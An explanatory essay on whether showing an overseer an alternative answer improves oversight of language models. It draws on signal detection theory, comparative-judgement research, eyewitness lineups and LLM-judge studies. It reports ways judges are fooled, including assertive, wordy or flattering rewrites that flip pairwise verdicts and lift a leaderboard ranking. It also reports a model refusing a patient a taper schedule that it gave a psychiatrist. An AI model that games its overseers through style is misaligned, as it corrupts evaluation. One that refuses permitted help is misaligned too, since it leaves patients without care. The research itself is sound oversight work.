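# Does showing an overseer what the model could have said improve oversight?

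## What the overseer is shown and how improvement is measured

An overseer is a person or AI system that judges what a language model writes. Developers use its verdicts to train the model, rank it in an evaluation, or decide whether a particular answer should reach a user. The overseer can read an answer by itself or beside an alternative answer to the same request. Researchers disagree about whether seeing the alternative improves oversight, partly because they count different things as improvement.

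Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she takes simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, and asks how to take the clarithromycin her doctor has just prescribed for a chest infection. The answer gives a dosing schedule, reminds her to finish the course and lists the antibiotic's usual side effects. Everything it says is correct, but it doesn't warn her against taking the two drugs together. Drug Safety Update's *simvastatin updated advice on drug interactions*, from the UK medicines regulator, lists clarithromycin as contraindicated with simvastatin because the combination raises the risk of muscle damage. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on cases drawn from real consultations between doctors, and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

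An overseer who reads only the answer finds nothing false in it. To catch the flaw, she has to remember the interaction or think to look it up. A pharmacist probably would, but a lay rater probably wouldn't. Language models used as overseers (LLM judges) can miss omissions too. In *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), an LLM judge scored answers to clinical scenarios and found no harmful omission in 477 of the 551 answers that a more structured evaluation had marked down for one. Two physicians who used the judge's scoring guide agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras attributes the misses more to the guide than to the judge.

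If the overseer sees the answer beside another that does warn about simvastatin, she no longer has to think of the warning herself. She still has to check whether it is correct, but that takes a minute.

Suppose instead that the second answer omits the interaction too. The overseer may then mistake this shared error for independent confirmation. Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) studied language models answering reworded versions of the same questions, and the odds of error were about eight times higher where the answers were inconsistent. Yet among the consistent but wrong cases, 78% had the identical wrong answer in all three rewordings. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a second answer by having eleven LLM judges answer each question themselves and then grade another model's answer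 with their own beside it. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the extra answer improved grading only for judges that got more than about half of the questions right. A judge whose own answer is wrong can reject a correct answer because the two don't match.

### Where the second answer comes from

The easiest alternative to produce is another sample from the same model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so sending the same request twice usually produces two different answers. Much of the human feedback used in training compares answers sampled this way. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers want raters to compare answers from the model in training, or from a closely related one, because models differ in their patterns of writing. But in the clarithromycin case, a model that doesn't know the fact, or tends to leave out warnings,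 may well omit this warning from both answers.

Evaluators who want to rank many models often compare each model's answer with the same baseline answer, because this requires fewer comparisons. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), ranking 22 models on 750 requests took 16,500 comparisons per LLM judge with a fixed baseline, against 173,250 when every model was compared with every other. The baseline answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

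A trusted reference answer is one that somebody has vouched for. A pharmacist might write an answer to the woman's question, and the overseer would mark the chatbot's reply against it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the standard arrangement for LLM judges, in which the judge receives the question, the reference and the answer under review, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". This suits questions with one right answer, but there can be many sound ways to advise someone about an antibiotic, and a reference gives only one.

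The overseer can also see an AI system argue for the alternative. In debate, one AI system would argue that the original reply is safe to send, another would argue for a reply that mentions simvastatin, and a judge would decide between them. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed.

The last kind is the model's output to a changed request. Strictly this isn't an alternative answer, since it answers a different question, but it can expose faults that no second answer to the original would. One patient in Gringras's scenarios has ten days of alprazolam left, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and no doctor who will prescribe more. He asks for a schedule for tapering off. In all five graded runs Anthropic's Claude Opus declined to give one. When the request came from a psychiatrist with a patient in the same position, all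 five runs included a schedule. The patient's answer alone could have reflected ignorance, and the doctor's version rules that out. (The two requests also differ in wording and in some clinical detail, so the contrast can't be put down to the asker's profession alone.)

### Grading one answer or choosing between two

In pointwise grading, also called absolute grading, the overseer scores one answer at a time on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 9. In pairwise grading, the overseer says which of two answers is better. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, also test a hybrid, in which an LLM judge sees both answers in one prompt and scores each separately. An overseer can thus see an alternative without having to choose between the two. A pharmacist, for example, could read two replies side by side and grade only one. Because an LLM judge's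 verdict can depend on which answer comes first, Wang and colleagues show the judge every pair twice, once in each order.

For training, developers fit a reward model to many such judgements so that it can score any new answer. They usually do this using an equation called the Bradley–Terry model. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

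Overseers who see an alternative may catch more flawed answers only because they reject more answers overall. An overseer who rejected everything would catch every flawed answer. Psychologists ran into the same problem in experiments on hearing and vision, and they deal with it using signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s.

A hit, in oversight, is the rejection of a flawed answer, and a false alarm is the rejection of a sound one. The theory treats the overseer's impression of each answer as a single number, the strength of the evidence that something is wrong. Flawed answers give higher numbers on average, but the numbers vary, and the two bell curves overlap. Discriminability, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves in units of their spread. The decision threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, is the point on the scale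 above which the overseer rejects. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the formula that recovers d' from the two observed rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, which gives c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. Landy measures it from the peak of the no-signal curve, so his threshold values aren't comparable with these.

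Imagine an overseer with 100 flawed answers and 100 sound ones to review, first alone and then each beside an alternative.

| | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Beside an alternative | 84 | 50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The overseer catches 15 more flawed answers and throws out 19 more sound ones. Her d' has not moved: 0.5 − (−0.5) in the first row, 1.0 − 0 in the second. She needs less evidence before she rejects, so she is stricter, but she is no better at telling the two kinds of answer apart. Overall accuracy even slips, from 69% to 67%. (Writers on signal detection call a low threshold "liberal", because the observer says "yes, there's a signal" freely. In oversight the liberal observer is the harsh one.)

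Showing a judge a real alternative can make it worse at telling faulty sentences from sound ones. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked an LLM judge to find errors in news summaries with the original article in front of it. When they added a correct summary written by a person, the judge flagged 93% of the faulty sentences, up from 84%, but also 70% of the sound ones, up from 31%. By the formula, d' fell from about 1.5 to about 1.0. Kumar and colleagues think the judge flagged true sentences because the reference summary didn't cover them. The result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries, and they found that adding a reference helped on questions with a single right answer.

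Material other than an alternative answer can also move the threshold. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges review recommendations, some with planted errors. Each recommendation came with an account of its own checking, which varied in detail. The judges caught nearly every error at every level of detail, but as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. A test with only flawed answers would not have detected this increase.

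Some situations may still call for a stricter overseer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to people checking AI-assisted work, describes over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The best threshold depends on how common flaws are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If one answer in ten is flawed, and missing a drug interaction is twenty times as bad as a needless rejection, the break-even likelihood ratio of flawed to sound is 9 × 1/20, or 0.45. The overseer should then reject even when the evidence fits a sound answer twice as well as a flawed one. But an overseer can become stricter without seeing a second answer. Landy notes that experimenters can shift people's criterion just by asking them to be more or less cautious. A second answer is therefore worth showing as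 an aid to detection only if it raises d'.

Analysts can't calculate d' directly from published rates when an overseer catches every flaw or never raises a false alarm, because z becomes infinite. They add half a case to each count to get a usable figure. The formula also assumes that both bell curves have the same spread, which analysts can't test with a single pair of rates. Small differences in d' between two conditions with very different thresholds are therefore somewhat suspect.

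### Which question the overseer is answering

An overseer might be asked which of two answers is better, whether a single answer is flawed, or whether it is good enough to use. Seeing an alternative answer can help with one of these judgments and hinder another.

An overseer needs a second answer to choose the better one, but the choice only ranks the two. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in training data is often just better than the other, and that both can be wrong. If two replies both omit simvastatin, an overseer may reasonably prefer the one with the clearer dosing schedule, and her choice doesn't reveal the omission. A preference also doesn't show that the answers differ much. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the LLM judge GPT-4o-mini scored the answers in each pair separately, and the scores differed by only 0.19 points on average on a ten-point scale. When made to choose,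 it still picked winners, and on many questions with almost no gap in score its choice changed from one run to the next.

The standard d' calculation applies when the overseer judges whether a single answer is flawed, and a forced choice between two answers needs a slightly different one. In the single-answer task, an alternative helps when it contains what the answer lacks, as with the reply that mentions simvastatin. It does harm when the overseer starts to treat every difference as a fault, which is how Kumar and colleagues explain their judge's false alarms.

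Judging whether an answer is good enough requires a standard from outside the pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that training reward models on comparisons teaches them which answer should score higher, but leaves open whether either is good. Overseers can similarly confuse relative quality with absolute quality. The original reply would look excellent next to one that told the woman to double her dose, despite the interaction. A reply with an adequate warning could look thin beside one that also described the symptoms of muscle damage, and an overseer might send it back unnecessarily.

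There are four main views on what to do with the second answer. Supporters of comparison hold that overseers should see two answers and choose, because they are more reliable at judging which of two answers is better than at judging how good one answer is. Supporters of grading each answer alone reply that seeing a second answer makes overseers more swayed by distractor features, which are appealing but irrelevant traits such as a confident tone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports this effect for LLM judges. Supporters of debate want each alternative to have an advocate, since an overseer may not see why a difference matters until someone argues about it. Supporters of consistency checks compare outputs that ought to agree, or to differ in a known way, and treat a mismatch as a sign that something is wrong, so the overseer doesn't have to pick a winner.

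## The case for comparison: differences are easier to judge than levels

Supporters of comparison start from the fact that people who couldn't say what a suitcase weighs can usually lift two and say which is heavier. Their evidence comes from people rather than LLM judges, and much of it is older than language models.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned the idea into a method of measurement. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and that these impressions form a bell curve around the item's position on a scale. Someone comparing two items picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. People therefore almost always put two items in the same order when they are far apart on the scale, but often reverse them when they are close. This meant Thurstone could estimate how far apart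 two items were from how often people chose one over the other. He could then measure things that have no physical unit, such as how serious people think different crimes are.

### Why choosing between two can be easier

Take an overseer whose d' is 1, and suppose that half the answers she sees are flawed. She judges them one at a time, with her threshold midway between the two bell curves. A flawed answer's impression then lies half a unit above the threshold on average, and a sound answer's half a unit below. Her accuracy is the share of each curve that falls on the correct side:

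single-item accuracy = Φ(d'/2)

Here Φ is the reverse of z, and turns a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion. Φ(0.5) is 69%.

Now give her one flawed answer and one sound one, and ask which is flawed. Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice. She is right whenever the flawed answer makes the stronger impression of a flaw. The gap between the two impressions averages d', but it is noisier than a single impression because both of them vary. If they vary independently, their variances add up to 2, so the spread of the gap is √2:

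two-item accuracy = Φ(d'/√2)

When d' is 1, this equals Φ(0.71), or 76%. Her accuracy rises by seven percentage points even though she reads answers no better than before, and she no longer needs a threshold.

The gain grows when the two impressions share some of their noise. A tired rater may find every reply slightly suspicious, and one who knows little about antibiotics may be uneasy about any dosing schedule. Moods and doubts like these push both impressions the same way, so they cancel when she compares. If the impressions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the gap is 2(1 − ρ), and the formula becomes:

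two-item accuracy with shared noise = Φ(d'/√(2(1 − ρ)))

At ρ = 0.5 she is right 84% of the time. Thurstone's law already included a term for this correlation. The correlation can also be negative, for example if one answer looks worse because the other looks good. The gain then shrinks, and at ρ = −1 it disappears.

However, the forced-choice observer knows that exactly one of the two items is the target. Any sign that the first answer is sound is therefore also a sign that the second is flawed, so the observer can use impressions of both to make a single judgment. Overseers rarely have this guarantee. For example, two replies about clarithromycin may both warn about simvastatin, or neither may.

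Much of the gain depends on the guarantee. Suppose the overseer has to say whether one answer is flawed, and she also sees a second answer that she knows is sound. If the noise in the two impressions is independent, the second impression gives her no information about the first answer, and her accuracy stays at 69%. If ρ is 0.5, she can use the second impression to correct for some of the shared noise. The best correction leaves a variance of 1 − ρ², which raises her accuracy to Φ(d'/(2√(1 − ρ²))), or about 72%. That is well short of 84%, and she gains even less if she doesn't know whether the second answer is sound.

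The catch matters less when the overseer only has to rank. One of two replies is nearly always at least slightly better than the other, so "which is better?" has an answer even without any guarantee. The formulas also treat a reply only as a strength of impression, so they leave out the possibility that the second reply mentions something the overseer hadn't thought of, which would raise d' itself.

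### Whether people compare as the theory assumes

The link between the two tasks holds even if the observer's impressions don't follow bell curves. Plotting her hit rate against her false-alarm rate as her threshold moves from strict to lax gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. According to the area theorem, the area under this curve for single items equals the proportion of correct answers in forced choice, provided that the observer picks the stronger of two impressions without favouring either position.

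Kellen, Singmann and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Violations in Forced-Choice Recognition Judgments*, tested the proviso on memory data from 63 people. Each person studied a list of 280 words, then took a test that mixed two kinds of trial: judging whether a single word was old or new, and choosing the old word from a pair. The standard theory fitted both kinds of trial together, and the single-word judgements alone predicted the choices in the pairs well. Models in which people sometimes judged only the left-hand word fitted hardly any better. Simulations indicated that the analysis would almost certainly have detected this shortcut if people had used it on a fifth of trials.

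In other experiments that Kellen and colleagues describe, people departed from the theory. In two of them, people were more often correct when the old word was at the top or on the left. In a third, which tracked eye movements, people made a considerable portion of their choices without looking at the second word. The words in that experiment were at opposite edges of the screen, which may have encouraged this. Someone who judges only one item in a pair loses the whole √2 advantage, so with a d' of 1 her accuracy drops from 76% back to 69%. Two long chatbot replies take much more work to read than two words, so people are presumably more tempted to skip one.

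A preference for one position lowers overall accuracy less but can badly distort a measurement. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* contrasts it with the threshold bias typical of single-item judgement. Suppose the overseer with a d' of 1 leans by half a unit towards choosing the left-hand answer as the flawed one. She then finds the flaw 86% of the time when it is on the left and 64% when it is on the right. Her average is still about 75%, but a researcher who always put the flawed answer on the left would greatly overrate her. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* warns of the same distortion in experiments where the two items appear one after the other. Showing each pair in both orders, as Wang and colleagues do with LLM judges, exposes the bias.

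### Traits that people can't judge alone

The formulas assume that a person viewing one item at least registers the trait that matters. Christopher Hsee, who studies decision-making, argued that people often don't. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), he asked people to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the one with the intact cover offered more. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries.

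Hsee's explanation is that some traits are hard to evaluate without a reference point. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so people who see only one dictionary give the number little weight, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. When people see the dictionaries side by side, they can compare the number of entries, and they then give it more weight than the cover.

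In *Less Is Better* (1998), Hsee found that when people judged each option on its own, they sometimes offered more for the plainly worse one. They offered more for 7 ounces of ice cream overflowing a 5-ounce cup than for 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup. In another study, they offered more for a set of 24 intact pieces of crockery than for a set with the same 24 pieces, plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones.

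| What people priced | Average offer when seen alone | Average offer when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary, 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |
| 7 oz of ice cream in a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 24 intact pieces of crockery | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| The same 24, 7 more intact and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |

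The ice cream and crockery studies are better evidence for comparison than the dictionary study. Someone might reasonably care more about a dictionary's cover than about extra entries, but it's hard to defend paying less for a set of crockery that contains everything in the other set and more. The studies also suggest that nobody judges an item in isolation. People who saw one serving of ice cream compared it with the cup in front of them. An overseer who reads one reply will likewise compare it with something, perhaps the last reply she read or a vague idea of what medical advice sounds like.

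The missing simvastatin warning is extremely hard to evaluate from one reply alone. A second reply that includes the warning makes the omission easier to judge, just as the second dictionary made the number of entries easier to judge. This is probably the best argument for showing overseers an alternative, and it doesn't depend on the forced-choice guarantee.

Hsee's results show that people rank options better when they see them together, though they provide little evidence about how well people judge level, meaning how good each option is. People who saw both servings of ice cream ranked them correctly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $1.85 was a better price for the larger one than $1.66. An overseer deciding whether a reply is good enough to send has to judge its level.

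In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that comparison can introduce errors of its own. He accepts that people judging one option overlook traits they can't evaluate, but people judging two can give too much weight to whatever differs between them. A shopper looking at two televisions side by side may pay extra for a slightly sharper picture that she would never notice at home. Sellers can exploit both weaknesses, by hiding a hard-to-evaluate defect from people who see one product or by choosing a flattering rival for people who see two. Sunstein concludes that neither way of judging is reliable in general, and that the choice should depend on the purpose. He thinks it would be better to see the whole range of options and their important traits, but this is often impractical.

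That seems right, and it limits what anyone can infer from Hsee. A second answer helps when it brings out a difference that matters, such as a simvastatin warning. It can equally draw attention to an irrelevant difference, such as bullet points.

### Seeing similar faces together

Police lineups offer a much larger body of evidence, and researchers usually know the right answer. A lineup contains one suspect, who may or may not be guilty, and usually five fillers, people who fit the description of the culprit but whom the police know to be innocent. The witness sees all the faces at once in a simultaneous lineup and one at a time in a sequential lineup. In a showup, the witness sees only the suspect.

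For many years psychologists advised against letting witnesses compare faces. In 1985 Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells argued that a witness who sees all the faces together tends to pick whoever looks most like the culprit, even when the culprit isn't there. This is the same problem as in forced choice, since the witness behaves as if one of the faces must be the target. Sequential lineups, which show faces one at a time, were meant to make witnesses check each face against memory. Early experiments found that they greatly reduced mistaken identifications of innocent suspects and only slightly reduced correct ones. By 2013, 30% of American police agencies had adopted them, at least as an option.

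The early studies relied on the ratio of correct to mistaken identifications, which changes with the witness's threshold. A witness with a d' of 1 and a threshold midway between the curves for guilty and innocent suspects identifies 69% of the guilty and 31% of the innocent in showups, a ratio of 2.2. If she requires one more unit of evidence before saying yes, she identifies 31% of the guilty and 7% of the innocent, and the ratio rises to 4.6 even though her memory is no better. Several later studies used ROC curves instead and found that witnesses did better with simultaneous lineups.

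John Wixted and Laura Mickes proposed diagnostic feature-detection theory in 2014 to explain why. Suppose a witness remembers a young man with a dark beard and large, piercing eyes. In a showup, an innocent man with a dark beard matches part of her memory, and she may give the beard too much weight. In a fair lineup, everyone has a dark beard, so she can see that it doesn't distinguish the culprit. She discounts it and concentrates on the eyes.

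*Testing encoding specificity and the diagnostic feature-detection theory of eyewitness identification* (Carlson, Hemby and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the theory with four features, two of which any plausible suspect would share with the culprit. Suppose each feature adds one unit of noise to the witness's impression, and each of the two unshared features also adds one unit of real difference between guilty and innocent faces. If she weighs all four, the difference is 2 and the noise has a spread of √4, so her discriminability, the difference divided by the spread, is 1. If she ignores the shared two, the difference is still 2 but the spread falls to √2, so her discriminability rises to 1.41. The improvement comes from removing noise, much as it does in Thurstone's law.

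The theory suggests that an overseer comparing two chatbot replies to the antibiotic question should be able to set aside the dosing schedule and the reminder to finish the course, which appear in both, and focus on the sentence about simvastatin. This helps when the shared material is correct, but if both replies give the same wrong dose, setting it aside will hide the error.

Carlson and colleagues tested the theory on 19,414 people, who each studied a face for five seconds, watched a two-minute video about animals, and then saw either a showup or a simultaneous lineup. Lineups gave better discrimination. A more demanding test used people who had seen only the inner part of the face, as if the culprit had worn a hood. Showing them complete faces later adds hair and ears they can't remember, which doesn't help them. The theory implies that this should harm showups more, since only people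 viewing a lineup can see that everyone's hair is similar. For showups, the area under the relevant part of the ROC curve fell by 21%, from 0.098 to 0.077. For lineups, it fell by 17%, from 0.035 to 0.029, which wasn't significant by the study's strict standard. Because the proportional falls are similar, the result supports the theory less strongly than the significance tests suggest.

A related prediction is that fillers can be too similar. In *Lineup fairness* (Carlson, Jones and colleagues, 2019), students saw lineups of computer-generated faces that were identical except for one, two or three features. They were least accurate overall when the faces were most alike. Comparison rules out the features that the faces share, so when faces are nearly identical, few features remain to tell them apart.

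### What changes when witnesses compare

The advantage of lineups over showups doesn't by itself prove that comparing faces sharpens judgement, because lineups can protect innocent suspects even when witnesses are guessing. A witness who guesses in a six-person lineup will pick an innocent suspect about one time in six, and the rest of her guesses will fall on fillers, which does no harm. In a showup, every mistaken "yes" falls on the suspect. Wixted and Mickes (2018), in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, separate this protection from sharper judgement. Empirical discriminability is how well a procedure sorts guilty suspects from innocent ones, and they think it should guide police policy. Underlying discriminability is how far apart guilty and innocent faces lie in the witness's mind, which researchers can estimate only with a model of how she decides. Underlying discriminability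 matters more for oversight, because wrongly picking a chatbot's second answer can do harm, unlike picking a filler.

Fillers absorbing guesses may not fully explain why lineups outperform showups. In the simulations reported in *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, this mechanism was too weak to account for the observed gap. The simulations came closer when witnesses' thresholds varied, which made showups worse and left simultaneous lineups largely unaffected.

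In 2020, Melissa Colloff and John Wixted published the experiment closest to an overseer's situation. Witnesses saw a suspect surrounded by five similar faces but could say yes or no only to the suspect. A mistaken witness therefore couldn't pick one of the other faces instead, and witnesses had no guarantee that the culprit was present. They still distinguished guilty from innocent suspects better than witnesses who saw the suspect alone. An overseer grading one answer with others in view is in roughly the same position, so the result suggests that comparison can help people judge a single item.

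Research on simultaneous and sequential lineups is less encouraging. In *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020) modelled the two procedures separately, because a witness in the usual sequential experiment stops at the first face she identifies and may never see the rest. They then estimated underlying discriminability from three sets of data.

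| Data | People | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 earlier studies | 3,871 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| New experiment | 589 | 1.83 | 1.89 |
| 8 studies since 2011 | 6,453 | 1.23 | 1.02 |

None of the differences was significant. Across all 10,913 people, the average advantage for simultaneous lineups was 0.09, and the median was 0.03. In the earlier studies and the new experiment, witnesses did want more evidence before identifying someone in a sequential lineup, but the eight later studies showed no such difference.

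Kaesler and colleagues leave open the possibility that comparing features helps. A simultaneous lineup also makes the witness choose among more faces at once, which is harder and may cancel the benefit. They also looked at the first face in each sequential lineup, which a witness judges before seeing any others. Discriminability for these first faces was 1.58, against 1.98 for simultaneous lineups. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it wasn't significant, and only 28 people had the culprit as their first face.

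In the most recent reply, *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) analysed a laboratory study of 6,230 people and found a d' of 1.96 for simultaneous lineups and 1.69 for sequential ones. In police data on 348 real witnesses in Houston, the estimates were 2.93 and 2.03. Nobody knows for certain which Houston suspects were guilty, so those figures depend on a model that also had to estimate how many were. *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model*, which uses a different theory of how witnesses decide, reports that witnesses were slightly but consistently better at detecting the culprit in simultaneous lineups.

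These findings may be compatible, because the procedures differ. The sequential lineups in the laboratory study and in Houston had no stopping rule, so witnesses saw every face whatever they said along the way. Kaesler and colleagues had already suggested that such procedures strain memory, since witnesses have to keep several faces in mind while trying to remember the culprit's. If that explains the gap, Wixted and Mickes have shown that comparing from memory hurts performance, and it's less clear that they have shown that comparing helps at all. It would then make sense to keep both answers on the overseer's screen.

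How witnesses discount shared features is also uncertain. Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, tracked the eyes of 100 people. In some lineups, they had digitally given every face the culprit's eyes, nose or mouth. People didn't look away from the shared feature, and looking at shared features less didn't predict better choices. People might discount a feature while still looking at it, so these results don't support the theory that witnesses discount shared features, but they don't rule it out either. Oddly, people were more accurate when the faces shared a feature. Pennekamp and colleagues suggest that a copied feature may look most natural on the face it came from. Every lineup contained the culprit, so the study didn't test whether comparison protects innocent suspects.

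The lineup studies make it plausible that people judge a single item somewhat better with similar items in view. The evidence for showing faces together is stronger when the alternative is showing one face alone (a showup) than when it is showing several faces one at a time. But *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* (2025), which tested each person on several blocks of faces, didn't find the usual advantage of lineups over showups.

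### Agreement among many comparisons

Thurstone's method has also become a practical tool, called comparative judgement. Assessors see pairs of essays and say which is better, instead of marking each one out of 20. Researchers then fit the Bradley–Terry model, the equation that developers use for reward models, to turn the choices into a score for each essay. One advantage is that a teacher's general severity cancels out when she compares two essays, like any other noise they share. If teachers gave marks instead, one might give 11 to an essay that another would give 14.

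Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, collected the original choices from 101 exercises of this kind. About three-quarters came from education, and the rest covered other subjects, including cold-brew coffee and posts in the Brazilian cabinet. The median exercise had 22 assessors and 40 items.

They calculated reliability in two ways. Scale separation reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't measurement error, and its median was 0.91. For split-halves reliability, they randomly divided the assessors into two groups, scored the items from each group's choices, and correlated the two sets of scores. The median was 0.79, which is lower partly because each group supplies only half the data. Both measures vary a lot, and in one exercise with nine novice assessors the split-halves figure was only 0.26.

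Reliability of this kind requires many comparisons. Kinnear and colleagues recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are items. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appears in about 20. For 40 essays, that means 400 comparisons, roughly half of the 780 possible pairs. Exercises with at least that many comparisons tended to reach a scale separation reliability of 0.8, which usually goes with acceptable agreement between groups of assessors. Some taste tests of coffee, ice cream or pizza fell short of 0.8 even with more than 100 comparisons per item, perhaps because people like different foods.

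An overseer approving a single reply has only one comparison to go on, and the meta-analysis can't show how reliable a single comparison is. It also had no data on the same assessors marking the same items on a fixed scale, so it doesn't establish that comparison is more reliable than grading. And because the model uses only the differences between scores, the scores average about zero whether the essays are excellent or dreadful.

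Assessors can also be reliable without being accurate. If they all preferred the longer essay, any two groups of them would produce nearly identical rankings, and reliability would be close to perfect even if length had nothing to do with quality. To measure accuracy, researchers need items whose quality they can check in some other way.

*Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) tested comparative judgments of reasoning on problems with known answers. Teams of volunteers solved the problems and wrote explanations of their reasoning. Other people then saw two explanations of the same problem and chose the better-justified one. When one team's solution was more accurate than the other's, online workers with no special training chose that team's explanation 62% of the time. Six experts who had studied and taught logic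 did so 74% of the time on a selection of the problems. The median time per choice was about 9 seconds for the online workers and about 14 for the experts.

The experts agreed on 81% of pairs. Two people who are each right 74% of the time and make independent mistakes would agree on about 62%. Some of the extra agreement comes from easy problems, where the experts were nearly always right, and the 81% also includes pairs with equally accurate solutions. But some of it may have arisen because the experts were persuaded by the same things, including some that had little to do with the right answer.

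The experts' accuracy also depended heavily on the problem. On one critical-reasoning question, they picked the explanation with the more accurate solution 96% of the time. On a question about updating probabilities, they did so 44% of the time, slightly below chance. Only 7% of the teams' answers to that question were correct, so in most pairs both explanations were at least partly wrong.

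## The case for grading each answer alone

Supporters of grading each answer alone accept that a second answer makes differences easier to see, but they object that this includes differences that have nothing to do with quality. Nearly all their evidence comes from LLM judges rather than people.

Suppose two replies to the clarithromycin question both leave out simvastatin and give the same dosing schedule, but one sounds more confident. If the overseer has to pick one, she can only choose by tone, even if she normally gives it very little weight. If she grades the replies separately out of seven, she may think the confident one deserves a 5.1 and the other a 5.0, and she writes down 5 for both.

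In this example, tone decides her choice because the replies differ in nothing else, not because comparing them has made her care more about it. If this is always the reason, distractor features decide only between answers of similar quality, where a wrong choice does little harm. Critics of comparison also make a stronger claim, that seeing two answers together gives surface differences more weight. If so, a confident reply without the simvastatin warning could beat a hesitant reply that includes it.

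### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

The main experiment comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, by Tuhina Tripathi and colleagues. They had OpenAI models rewrite answers to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and told the models not to change facts or figures, or even correct mistakes. One answer to an arithmetic puzzle said that 15 people had boarded a bus, when the right number was 38. The assertive version said it was "indisputable" that 15 people had boarded. The wordy version reached 15 "upon meticulous examination of the conditions delineated", and the flattering one began by thanking the user for an interesting problem.

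The first of their two datasets has 400 requests, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program can check. One request is for a summary of how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs, with certain keywords and some bullet points. The original answers and the rewrites followed all three rules, and the researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

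The second dataset was MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from six language models. No program can check these answers, so the researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer and asked the judge again. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

The four judges were a small and a large model from each of two families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For pairwise grading, they saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie. For pointwise grading, they scored each answer from 1 to 7.

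| Judge | Flips, pairwise | Flips, pointwise | Ties on equal answers, pairwise | Ties on equal answers, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

About 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with about 9% of pointwise verdicts. The three kinds of rewrite worked almost equally well, and the large judges were no more resistant than the small ones. In pairwise grading, the judges also hardly ever called a tie, although every pair in that test should have been one.

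Tripathi and colleagues then tried to manipulate a leaderboard. They ranked the six MT-Bench models, made the answers of the bottom three more assertive, and ranked all six again. The edited models climbed sharply under pairwise grading and less under pointwise grading. However, the bottom three models under pairwise grading weren't the same as those under pointwise grading, so this comparison is less controlled than the others.

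All three rewrites were meant to be appealing, so the 35% flip rate includes any flips that a neutral rewording would have caused. MT-Bench has no official right answers, so a flip shows that style moved the judge but not that the new verdict was wrong.

### Is pointwise grading sound, or only coarse?

Pointwise judges may resist distractors because they concentrate on what they are supposed to judge, or because their scale is too coarse to register small differences of any kind. High tie rates on equal answers can't show which explanation is right, since a judge who gave everything a 6 would also tie every time.

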